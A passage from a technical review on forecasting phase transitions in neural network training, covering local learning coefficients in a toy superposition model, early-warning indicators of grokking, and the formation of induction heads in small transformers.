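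Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, directly measures the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks as ε^c, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent c is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A direction in which the loss rises as w² allows a range of 2√ε, so it contributes 1/2 to c. A direction with w⁴ contributes 1/4, and a flat direction contributes nothing. At an ordinary minimum with d parameters, the loss is quadratic in every direction, so c = d/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives this same value as the upper limit for the learning coefficient of a singular model. A lower LLC means a larger volume of nearly equally good parameters.

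Counting directions is enough to find c for the pentagon and hexagon. The model has 18 parameters. The hexagon has one flat direction, so c = 17/2 = 8.5, and the pentagon has four, so c = 14/2 = 7. A pentagon that outputs a guess for the sixth feature needs specific values for that feature's bias and arrow, so its c is also 8.5.

| Solution | Features stored | Loss | LLC from theory | LLC estimated by sampling |
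|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one corner dead, two guesses | 3 | 0.153 | – | 4.1 |
| Square, one guess | 4 | 0.104 | – | 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, one guess | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

### The crossing

Bayesian learning doesn't pick a single setting of the parameters. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses which settings are plausible before any data, and multiplies the weight of each setting by exp(−nL), where n is the number of samples and L the loss. The result, called the posterior, is the distribution of a noisy system at temperature 1/n. In a region with lowest loss L, the exponential keeps mainly the parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of L. Their volume is proportional to n^(−c), so the region's total weight is about exp(−nL) n^(−c), and minus its logarithm is the free energy:

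F = nL + c log n.

This is the background section's free energy multiplied by n. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the LLC term grows only logarithmically. With little data, a simple region that fits poorly can therefore have the lower free energy, but with enough data the region that fits better does.

Suppose region A has L = 0.10 and c = 2, and region B has L = 0.09 and c = 6. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 4 log n, or at n of about 3,230.

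| Samples n | F of region A | F of region B | Share of the posterior in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 131.4 | below 0.001% |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 225.6 | 0.003% |
| 3,000 | 316.0 | 318.0 | 12% |
| 3,230 | 339.2 | 339.2 | 50% |
| 3,500 | 366.3 | 364.0 | 91% |
| 4,000 | 416.6 | 409.8 | 99.9% |

This is a first-order transition, and the slope of the lower free energy with respect to n drops from 0.101 to 0.092 at the crossing. As in the tilted potential, nothing special happens inside the occupied region as n approaches the crossing.

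The gap between the two free energies can be used to forecast the crossing. It is 17.6 at n = 1,000 and 10.4 at n = 2,000, and a straight line through these values reaches zero at 3,440, only slightly too late. Knowing L and c for both regions gives the exact crossing, but errors in these values shift the forecast. An error of 0.5 in the LLC difference moves the predicted crossing by about 460 samples. If the two losses are equal, there is no crossing, and the region with the lower LLC has the lower free energy at every n. *Patterning* (2026) uses the LLC in this way to determine which of several equally good solutions the posterior favours.

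### The predicted transition in the posterior

The formula is exact only as n goes to infinity, so it might fail at a few hundred samples. Chen and colleagues tested it on the step from pentagon to hexagon. The hexagon's loss is 0.0206 lower than the pentagon's, and its LLC is 1.5 higher. They also included a constant for the prior, which favours small weights. Because the hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, this constant adds 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon's. The predicted crossing is at n = 601. The prior matters at this sample size, since the crossing would be near 445 without the constant.

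They then sampled the posterior with a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. For every n they drew ten data sets and ran six walks on each. They classified each sample by the number of corners of its polygon and the number of positive biases. The pentagon dominated below n = 600 and the hexagon above n = 700, though below about n = 400 the samples were too spread out to classify reliably.

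Two smaller versions of the model also agree with the theory. With five inputs, the pentagon replaces the square. With four, the square already has zero loss, so the theory predicts no transition, and the samples showed none. Few other forecasts have so far been tested on a system where no transition should occur.

The numerical match is less secure because Chen and colleagues' probability model uses half the squared error, but their prediction uses a loss without the factor of one half. With that factor included, the same formula gives a crossing near n = 1,320. The match therefore depends on the sampler having used the loss without it.

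### What gradient descent does instead

In ordinary training, n is fixed and only the number of steps grows. Chen and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples in batches of 20, starting near a square. The loss plateaued between sudden drops, and each plateau matched a solution in their catalogue. In a typical run, the network stored three features, then four, then five, moving through the first three rows of the table of solutions. Its loss fell from 0.153 to 0.104 to 0.069 and its estimated LLC rose at each drop, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100, and the plateaus again matched the catalogue.

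From this they propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves from one region to another, there is some n at which the posterior makes the same move. They don't claim the reverse, and they note that the two kinds of transition need not correspond. When the loss drops, the hypothesis mainly requires the LLC to rise, as it did in every transition they observed. The free energies of the regions also crossed in most cases. The analysis was inconclusive for two transitions between squares with several dead corners, because the crossing would occur at such a small n that the neglected terms could determine the result.

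Simpler explanations also fit this evidence. The deep linear networks described earlier also add one pattern at a time when they start from small weights. Any account in which a network adds features one by one predicts opposing staircases, whether or not the account involves a Bayesian posterior.

Gradient descent also departed from the free energy's predictions in two ways. At n = 1,000, the formula implies that the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon, yet no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment. If so, the pentagon is a metastable state, like the minima that compete under weight decay. Some runs did move from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a guess. That move lowers the loss by 0.007 and raises the LLC by 1.5, so by the same formula it lowers the free energy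 only when n is above about 1,600. At n = 1,000 it raises the free energy, and the plain pentagon should be about 30 times as probable as the one with a guess.

Both facts hold because gradient descent responds to the slope at the network's current position and can't compare volumes in distant regions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) analyses similar toy models under gradient descent with very small steps. It finds that arrangements of arrows that fully use the hidden dimensions are stable fixed points, which helps explain why a network stays in one.

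Even methods for sampling the posterior can get stuck. When Chen and colleagues raised n to 4,000, most of their random walks started in the pentagon with a guess and rarely left it. Only one of those found the hexagon, and the measured share of hexagons mainly reflected where the walks had started. The barrier's height in the exponent is n times the rise in loss, so more data makes the preferred region more dominant but also harder to reach.

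The same gap appears in a study of attention, the mechanism by which language models move information between words. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares a Bayesian theory with networks trained by Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The two agree because the researchers first removed the runs that had become stuck in worse minima. Those runs matter most for forecasting, because the theory predicts a transition that never happens in them. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that SGD over long times behaves like diffusion through a porous landscape whose geometry the learning coefficient describes. If that is right, the free energy could describe where training eventually ends up, but the toy-model runs show that getting there can take much longer than training lasts.

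### Estimating the LLC

Counting flat directions works for a hexagon but not for most networks, and general formulas are still incomplete. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an earlier formula misses some known values by a wide margin. Researchers therefore estimate the LLC by letting the network jitter. Starting from the current parameters w*, they follow the gradient with added noise and a weak pull back towards w*, a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The more directions in which the loss rises steeply, the higher the average loss of the jittering network. At temperature T the average excess over the loss at w* is about cT, and the usual choice is T = log n / n, so

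estimated LLC = (n / log n) × (average loss during sampling − loss at w*).

For n = 5,000 the temperature is 0.0017, and a pentagon with c = 7 should show an average excess of 0.012.

The calculation assumes that the sampler stays in one region. If it moves into a region of lower loss, the average falls and the estimate can become negative. This happened to Chen and colleagues at the solutions with several dead corners when they used the same settings throughout a run. For the estimates in the table of solutions, they chose a separate step size for each group of solutions, over a hundredfold range, and discarded every chain (a single sampling run) that spent more than 5 per cent of its samples below the starting loss. Choosing step sizes this way requires knowing which solution the network is in, and during training nobody knows in advance which one comes next. The discarded chains are also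 interesting, because a sampler that reaches a region of lower loss has found a competing region before training did. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such escapes precede a transition.

The remaining errors are large enough to make a forecast unreliable. Using the estimated LLCs instead of the exact ones moves the predicted transition from pentagon to hexagon from 601 to about 540. Those estimates are averages over several chains. The standard deviation between chains was 0.85 for the pentagon and 0.59 for the hexagon, so a forecast based on a single chain for each would typically fall between 210 and 920.

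Other tests show bias as well as scatter. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated the LLC of linear networks, for which there is a known formula. The estimates followed the right curve as the networks grew but were roughly 13 per cent too low. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, recovered 99 per cent of the exact value on a similar problem after tuning the sampler against the known answers. They had no known answers to tune against for small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on modular addition. The LLCs of networks that differed only in their random starts had a standard deviation of 80, compared with 16 for the sampling error within one network. Nine times as much sampling reduced the 80 only to 76.

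The computation required is another obstacle. Shirodkar and Narayanan used 4,400 passes through the network for each estimate, so making 100 estimates over a 20,000-step training run would take about 22 times as much computation as the training itself.

### Finding the competitor in advance

Even a perfect estimate of the LLC would describe only the region the network currently occupies. The LLC stays roughly constant on a plateau and jumps when the network moves, so it can detect a transition but gives no advance warning. Chen and colleagues measured it every 30 epochs, or 1,500 steps, and smoothed over six measurements, so any rise that appears to begin before the loss drops could come from the smoothing.

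Forecasting a crossing also requires L and c for the region that will have the lower free energy afterwards, and therefore a set of parameters inside that region. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues find such parameters using symmetry and algebra, though they don't claim to have found every solution. In a larger network, the practical way to find a region is to train a network that ends up in it. Someone who trains the same network many times could collect the regions that earlier runs reached and rank them for the next run, but the ranking wouldn't predict when the jump will happen.

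Lakkapragada tried to predict when transitions occur from the free energy alone. The hypothesis, modelled on the Arrhenius law for chemical reaction rates, was that the logarithm of the time between transitions depends linearly on the change in free energy. In 60 runs of the toy model, the fitted line sloped upwards, against the hypothesis, but it sloped downwards with a cruder method of detecting transitions. Lakkapragada judged the test inconclusive. One reason to doubt the hypothesis itself is that the wait for a jump depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in their free energy. Lakkapragada names a method for estimating such barriers as the next step.

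### Fluctuations, falling LLCs and a reinforcement-learning test

The toy model can also change continuously, with the share of features it represents rising to 1 as its size or data vary. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) looked for the growing fluctuations that critical slowing down should produce around this transition. Below the transition, the standard deviation of the share of represented features rose only mildly. The relative variation of the loss had no peak near the transition, so watching the loss would have given no warning.

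The LLC doesn't always change in the same direction either. Shirodkar and Narayanan followed a single run of the toy model with much sparser data, and its estimated LLC fell from 0.243 at the start to 0.075 after the main transition at step 250. The first value comes from random starting weights, where the network is not at a minimum and the LLC has no clear meaning, so the result doesn't contradict the staircases. But an alarm triggered by a rising LLC would have missed this transition. The comparison uses only steps 0 and 250, so it can't show whether any of the measured quantities changed early.

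The broadest test of the staircase pattern outside supervised learning is in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the free-energy formula to this case in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replacing the loss with regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward). They trained agents to find a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was often in the top left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. A typical agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. The average LLC over 25 agents was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

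The phases were well separated, but Elliott and colleagues had chosen the settings that gave the largest share of runs with both transitions. At some other settings, agents skipped the middle phase and went straight from the first to the third. A forecast based on the crossing between the first two phases would have predicted the wrong next phase. The LLC also declined slowly during the third phase while the agent's behaviour hardly changed, so the estimate can drift without a transition. Elliott and colleagues derive the critical amount of data for a crossing, but they use the theory only for qualitative predictions about training. They describe the relation between the posterior and SGD as an open problem. The same problem arises in language models, where researchers have also used the LLC to identify stages of training.

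## Grokking, where curvature rises before generalisation

Training loss is often close to zero for thousands of steps before a network groks, and it gives almost no warning of the change. Researchers have therefore looked for warnings in the curvature of the loss surface, the weights and the network's internal representations. Several of these indicators change before generalisation in nearly every run that groks. There is much less evidence from runs that never grok, and most of it counts against using these indicators as warnings.

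### The standard experiment

Alethea Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. In addition modulo 97, sums wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12, so 90 + 10 gives 3. Researchers train the network on some of the 9,409 (97 × 97) possible questions and test it on the rest. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, uses a typical version in which a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 parameters trains on half the questions with a weight decay of 1. Such networks memorise the training questions in only a few hundred steps, but Xu's took about 2,900 steps to reach 90 per cent accuracy on the test questions.

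A network can fit the training questions by storing each answer separately, which doesn't help with new questions, or by learning a rule. Transformers that have grokked modular addition represent each number as a set of angles, so adding two numbers becomes adding angles, which wrap round automatically.

*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to the size of the weights. Plotted against weight size, the training loss is L-shaped (low above a certain size) and the test loss is U-shaped (low only in a middle range). A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalises only after weight decay has slowly shrunk the weights into the middle range. Holding the weights at a fixed size almost eliminated the delay. This account fits Yang's runs, in which networks with weaker weight decay generalised much later.

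The loss surface depends only on the training questions, so it does not measure generalisation directly. Any warning from it must come from the change in the weights that produces generalisation, and the same kind of change could also occur without generalisation.

### A theory in which a second minimum takes over

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, treat grokking as a first-order transition. Their networks have one hidden layer and train with added noise and weight decay until they settle, so the weights follow a Bayesian posterior like the one in the toy model of superposition. For addition modulo P with N hidden units, the control parameter is

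u = 2σₐ²P² / (Nσ⁴),

where σ² is the strength of the noise and σₐ² sets the typical size of the output weights. Less noise means a larger u. Training time does not appear in the formula.

The order parameter, r, is how strongly a hidden unit's weights follow a wave of one particular frequency across the numbers. Such waves are the building blocks of the solution with angles. Apart from a constant, minus the logarithm of the probability of r has the form

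P × (r² − c r⁴ + g r⁶).

Here c grows with u and with the network's remaining error. Rubin and colleagues added the last term, a penalty, to keep the problem solvable. With g = 1, a second minimum appears when c reaches 1.73 and is as deep as the first when c reaches 2. The curvature at r = 0 is 2P for every value of c.

The theory's main prediction about warnings is that this curvature stays constant. A unit that has not yet learned a wave therefore fluctuates in the same way however close the transition is, so there is no critical slowing down to detect. The curvature does not even show the uninformative decline seen in untrained deep linear networks.

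The transition happens over a range of noise levels. When a few units move to the second minimum, the network's error falls, which lowers c and keeps the remaining units from following immediately. Rubin and colleagues compare these first units to droplets in a condensing vapour. In their calculation for P = 401, the mixed phase begins at a noise strength of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error falls by 30 per cent over that range.

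Rubin and colleagues suggest a few units with unusual weights as a possible precursor. Before the transition, the share of units in the second minimum is roughly exp(−P × gap), where the gap is the difference in height between the two minima of the bracketed expression. For P = 401, a gap of 0.01 puts about 2 per cent of the units there, and a gap of 0.05 about two in a billion. Outliers would become visible only when the minima were almost equal in height. On a related task, learning a cubic polynomial, they measured such rare units by pooling the hidden units of 200 networks. They did not test whether outliers could give early warning of the transition.

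It is also unclear how much of this applies to an ordinary training run. The modular version of the theory assumes training on all P² questions, which leaves none for testing, so it describes how the network acquires features but not the delay before it generalises. The calculation also concerns settled networks, so, like free energies computed from the LLC, it does not show when gradient descent will make the jump.

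### The commutator defect

Xu's indicator starts from the surface of an ordinary run. It measures how much the order of two training steps matters:

1. Draw two random batches of training data, A and B.
2. From the current weights, take one gradient step on A and then one on B.
3. Go back to the same starting weights and take the steps in the opposite order.
4. Measure the distance between the two end points and divide it by the lengths of the two first steps multiplied together.

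In symbols, with g for a batch's gradient at the starting weights and η for the step size,

defect = |w(AB) − w(BA)| / (|η g_A| × |η g_B|).

If the gradients were the same everywhere, both orders would lead to the same point and the defect would be zero. On a curved surface, the first step changes the gradient used in the second. For small steps, the difference between the end points is η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where H is the Hessian for each batch. The method takes only four gradient computations and no Hessian calculation.

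For example, a single weight starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1. At 0, batch A has gradient 1 and curvature 3, and batch B has gradient 2 and curvature 1. A step on A and then on B moves the weight to −0.29, while the reverse order moves it to −0.24. The difference is 0.05, and dividing it by 0.1 × 0.2, the product of the two batches' step lengths from 0, gives a defect of 2.5.

If both gradients become ten times smaller while the curvatures stay the same, the defect rises to 25. The defect is a curvature divided by a gradient, so it can grow because the surface becomes more curved or because the gradients shrink, as they do once a network has fitted its training data. In general, both probably contribute. The defect also depends on how much the batches differ, since two identical batches give zero on any surface.

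Critical slowing down requires a curvature that falls to zero, so a rising defect is not an example of it. The formulas for critical slowing down therefore do not predict how early the defect should rise, and this lead time has to be measured experimentally.

Xu instead interprets grokking geometrically, as a network confined to a narrow path from which it eventually escapes. During grokking on modular arithmetic, a single direction accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the movement of the attention weights, and the defect was nearly perpendicular to the few directions in which the weights moved. The near-right angle is weak evidence on its own, because in a space of 290,000 dimensions almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to a 24-dimensional subspace. The subspace in which the weights moved contained two to three times as much of the defect as random subspaces of the same size.

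### Tests on commands and brackets

In the modular experiments, the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) repeats the test on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained a transformer of about 1.5 million parameters on 2,048 examples. In the Dyck task, a network reads a string of 24 brackets and outputs the nesting depth at each position. A transformer of about 150,000 parameters learned this from 50 strings.

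Xu measured the defect every 100 to 500 steps, taking the median over five pairs of batches. The alarm triggers when this median exceeds 20 and is also more than ten times the median of the run's first three measurements. A network counts as having grokked once its test accuracy is at least 98 per cent in three consecutive evaluations.

On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of them and never went off in the other. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and Xu's table lists an alarm before grokking in all 15, although the summary gives 14. Lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

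These figures depend heavily on how grokking is defined. In a second analysis, Xu dates it from when test accuracy first reaches 95 per cent. The average lead for three Dyck runs then falls from about 4,700 steps to 800, although the alarms trigger at the same step as before. For three SCAN runs, it falls from about 5,800 steps to 2,000.

### An alarm at a nearly fixed step

For SCAN, Xu fits the law

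lead = 0.149 t^1.18,

where t is the step at which the network groks. The fit explains 99 per cent of the variation. Because the exponent is above 1, Xu concludes that slower runs get proportionally more warning, up to 97 per cent of the run.

The law can't hold beyond about 39,000 steps, because the lead it predicts is then longer than the run itself and the warning would have to come before training began. One of the runs used to fit the law grokked at step 115,000, for which the law predicts a lead of about 140,000 steps. The true lead was 112,000. The corresponding law for Dyck, 0.239 t^1.13, fails beyond about 51,000 steps, and the slowest Dyck run took 68,000.

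The individual SCAN runs suggest a simpler description.

| Learning rate | Step of the alarm | Step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 14,500; 27,000; 14,000 |
| 0.0001 | 700; 1,700; 1,000 | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 800; no alarm | 1,700; 2,500 |

Grokking times differ by a factor of 68, but all the alarms fall between steps 700 and 3,000. An alarm that always sounded at step 1,000, without measuring anything, would have a lead of t − 1,000. Fitting the same kind of law to those leads on the same 11 runs gives an exponent of 1.21 and again explains 99 per cent of the variation. A fixed alarm always produces an exponent above 1, because the steps before the alarm make up a smaller share of a longer run. The fit is close because the lead is mostly t itself.

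The law is little help in predicting the grokking time from the alarm, which is what someone watching a run needs to do. Under the law, an alarm at step 1,500 is compatible with grokking at about step 4,700 or about step 29,000. The two runs at a learning rate of 0.0005 whose alarms came at that step grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000.

The Dyck runs show the same thing. At a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came at step 200 for all three random starts, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Measurements were at least 100 steps apart, so step 200 was the third measurement at the latest, and the alarm came within the period used to set its baseline. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the alarm times varied, but the run with the earliest alarm, at step 1,000, grokked last, at 44,000, and the run with the latest alarm, at 13,500, grokked first, at 29,000.

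The defect seems to mark a real change early in training, perhaps the end of memorisation. Its lead times are long mostly because the networks then took a long time to generalise, and that delay depends heavily on the learning rate.

### Runs that never grokked, and interventions

Xu's companion paper on modular arithmetic includes two formulas, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, on which the networks never generalised. Test accuracy stayed at or below 78 per cent, yet the defect grew 30- to 50-fold, well above the tenfold rise that triggers the alarm. A stricter threshold would not clearly prevent these false alarms, because Xu reports overlapping growth of 10- to 1,000-fold during grokking. Xu concludes that a rise in the defect is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. The SCAN run that grokked without an alarm suggests that a tenfold rise is not strictly necessary either.

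For SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports "no false positives" among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of those networks grokked. The alarm may still have gone off in them, so its false-alarm rate remains unknown on all three tasks.

Xu also tried to change the defect directly, to see whether grokking would follow.

| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
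| One large push in the direction of the defect | No effect | Never grokked | About 50% faster |
| Repeated small random pushes | No effect | 32% faster | 40% faster |
| Removing all movement outside the learned path | Never grokked | 2.3 times slower | About 50% slower |
| Penalising such movement | Never grokked | Never grokked | Slower |

The results of raising the defect differ between tasks, and the SCAN figure is doubtful. Xu gives the speed-up relative to the fastest unmodified network, but that network grokked at about step 9,500 and the one given random pushes at about step 8,500, only 11 per cent sooner. In the main experiment, all three networks trained at the same learning rate grokked sooner than that without any pushes.

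The results for suppressing the defect are more consistent, but they have a simpler explanation, which is that confining a network to a small part of its parameter space would slow almost any kind of learning. The delay on Dyck, from about step 2,900 to about step 4,500, is also smaller than the difference between random starts.

### Indicators in the loss curve, outputs and representations

Other researchers have looked for warning signs other than curvature. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) track the network's movement on the loss surface. They filter the smooth part out of the training loss over the first 400 steps and measure the energy of the oscillations that remain. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) record the probability the network assigns to the correct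 answer for each of 100 training questions, and fit a linear rule to how these probabilities change over a short window. They raise an alarm when the rule's error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

Two indicators published in April 2026 are computed from representations, meaning the activations just before the output layer. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) computes the covariance of these activations over 512 training questions and the entropy of its eigenvalues. The entropy is 1 if the activations vary equally in every direction and 0 if they vary along a single line. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) groups test questions by their correct answer and divides the average squared distance between the groups' centres by the average squared spread within groups. The indicator raises an alarm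 when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

| Indicator | Source | Runs in the main test | Lead | Runs that never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss oscillations | Notsawo and colleagues | A grid of learning rates and weight decays | Up to 9,600 steps, but no date | Included, false alarms not counted |
| Error of a linear rule for the outputs | Wang and colleagues | 17 | 1,068 steps (median) | 12, with alarms in 6 |
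| Spectral entropy | Truong and colleagues | 10 | 1,020 steps (mean) | 1 of another design, which crossed the threshold |
| Class separation | Golwala | 8 | 950 steps (mean) | None |

The oscillations can predict whether a network will grok, but not when. Notsawo and colleagues map oscillation energy against learning rate and weight decay, and the result looks like their map of test accuracy after 10,000 steps against the same settings. The resemblance is suggestive, but the two settings influence both quantities, so a rule based on the settings alone might predict grokking just as well. Some networks that had not generalised by step 10,000 might also have done so later. The researchers also measured the Hessian's largest and smallest eigenvalues. The smallest stayed near zero and turned negative only during sudden jumps in the loss, so it gave no advance warning of them.

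Spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 when the networks grokked, at about step 14,400. Truong and colleagues use that average as their critical threshold and state that every run crossed it before generalising. But entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks generalised before reaching the threshold. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which gives a warning when entropy drops by more than 0.05 within a moving window. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, that rule gave a warning in only five of ten runs.

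Truong and colleagues also fit a formula for the remaining time,

steps left = 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65,

and report an average error of 4.1 per cent. They measured that error one step before grokking, when a forecast is no longer of use. Over the whole run, the formula explains about half of the variation, and its 95 per cent interval is about 6,000 steps either way. The most informative result is the control. A simpler network without attention memorised a smaller addition table, and its entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but it had not generalised after 80,000 steps. Representations can evidently become concentrated without becoming useful.

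The alarm based on class separation came 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking in all eight of Golwala's main runs, while the size of the weights dropped only after grokking. But the indicator uses test questions together with their correct answers, so it is close to a measure of generalisation itself. In another five runs, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. It was 7 per cent in one run, between 32 and 37 per cent in three and 99 per cent in the last, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. A plain alarm on test accuracy, set at a few per cent, might have sounded at nearly the same time. The lead also depends on the amount of data. In single runs, the alarm came 3,400 steps before grokking with 20 per cent of the questions used for training, 500 steps after it with 40 per cent, and at the moment of grokking with half.

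Of these four studies, only the one by Wang and colleagues reports both detections and false alarms. On new random starts, their main rule detected four of five networks that grokked and gave false alarms for six of twelve that did not. Lowering the threshold from ten times the baseline to five, and dropping the requirement for two consecutive windows, caught all five but raised the false-alarm rate to 92 per cent. The main rule's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate is 0.30, far below that of the best indicators in the *Didinium* experiments. On another set of random starts, the main rule detected nothing. Wang and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.93, but that figure comes from ranking whole runs by their alarm scores and does not require the alarm to come before the transition.

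### 466 runs scored as forecasts

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, on 466 grokking runs, before applying the lessons to language models. Some networks were transformers learning modular arithmetic, and others were simple networks learning handwritten digits, as in *Omnigrok*. Howe intervened in many of the runs, for example by holding the weights at a fixed size, which changed the time of generalisation by a factor of up to about 100.

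Each forecaster could raise only one alarm per run. Howe chose the thresholds on training runs only and allowed false alarms in at most 5 per cent of the negative runs. Howe also separated negative runs that had merely run out of training steps, where an alarm might be correct, from runs in which the network had learned a structure that did not generalise.

Forecasting worked well when the training recipe was unchanged. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on the digits task, or 60 per cent of the delay between memorising and generalising. It raised no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. Howe then registered four predictions before training new networks, some with the weights held at a size new to the forecaster. All four predictions held, and the median warning was 18,000 steps.

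The same methods failed when Howe fitted them to untreated runs and tested them on runs with interventions. Weight size alone had been a good predictor because untreated networks generalise once their weights have shrunk far enough. Its median warning fell to zero when the interventions kept the weights at sizes where untreated networks never generalise. The combined forecaster also failed because it relied on weight size to suppress false alarms. A single probe of the content of the representations still gave median warnings of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms.

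Howe partly solved this by combining the content probe with a range of weight sizes taken from earlier experiments on what causes the delay. This rule detected every transition in the treated runs, with a median warning of 12,400 steps. Thresholds fitted to data from one task, arithmetic or digits, did not work on the other.

On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5 per cent. In some of the negative runs, the network had built the complete structure for the task but could not generalise for another reason. These networks showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before generalising. An indicator that rises with progress will give false alarms in such runs. None of the studies of the defect, spectral entropy or class separation included negative runs of this kind.

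In validation, a spectral probe that needed no correct answers gave 34,200 steps of warning, the project's most impressive figure. Howe preregistered a confirmation test on new data, and the probe failed it by giving warnings in runs that had learned the wrong structure. When Howe examined the runs one by one, he found that the probe had mainly been detecting which networks had received an intervention rather than which were about to generalise.

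## Induction heads in small language models, where forecasts are scored against false alarms

Researchers can build and test a warning more easily when they know what a network must assemble before it gains a skill. The clearest such case in language models is induction heads, small circuits that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in its input. They form abruptly, and only after a simpler component is in place.

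### A circuit with two parts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" earlier in the text. This works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences, so the pair need not have appeared in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

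A transformer layer contains several attention heads. Each lets a token collect information from earlier tokens, which it selects by comparing the current token with each of them. At the second "cat", the induction head has to find "sat", but nothing in the token "sat" shows that it came after "cat". A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, therefore has to copy information about each token onto the next one. The induction head can then find "sat" by the information it holds about "cat". A network with only one attention layer cannot do this copying first, and it never forms induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each token came with some information about its predecessor. With this change, one-layer networks learned to use their context much better, and deeper networks did so earlier in training.

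"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures how abrupt the change is by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The loss at the later token was lower by less than 0.15 nats before the change and by about 0.4 nats after it. (Lowering the loss by one nat multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.7.) The improvement came between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which for a large model is perhaps the first 1 to 2 per cent of the run. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump there, too late to give early warning of the transition.

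Theory suggests that curvature may not give a warning either, at least for the first half of the circuit. *Phase Transitions in Attention* analyses a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token, with the number of training sequences as the control parameter. With standard softmax attention, the layer at first attends to all tokens equally. At about 300 sequences, a second minimum, in which the layer attends to the previous token, becomes equally deep, and the preferred state jumps. This is a first-order transition, so the occupied minimum need not flatten beforehand. With linear attention, a simplified kind, the layer begins to use its context through a continuous transition, and the copying pattern then develops gradually. Like the free-energy calculations for other networks, this analysis gives little information about timing within a run.

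### Stages in the LLC

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the formation of induction heads with the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of the loss surface. Their main model was a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and about 3.4 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text. They estimated the LLC at snapshots throughout the run, using the noisy sampling described for the toy model of superposition, and divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve.

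| Stage | Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use word position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop while the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the use of context improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No clear change found |

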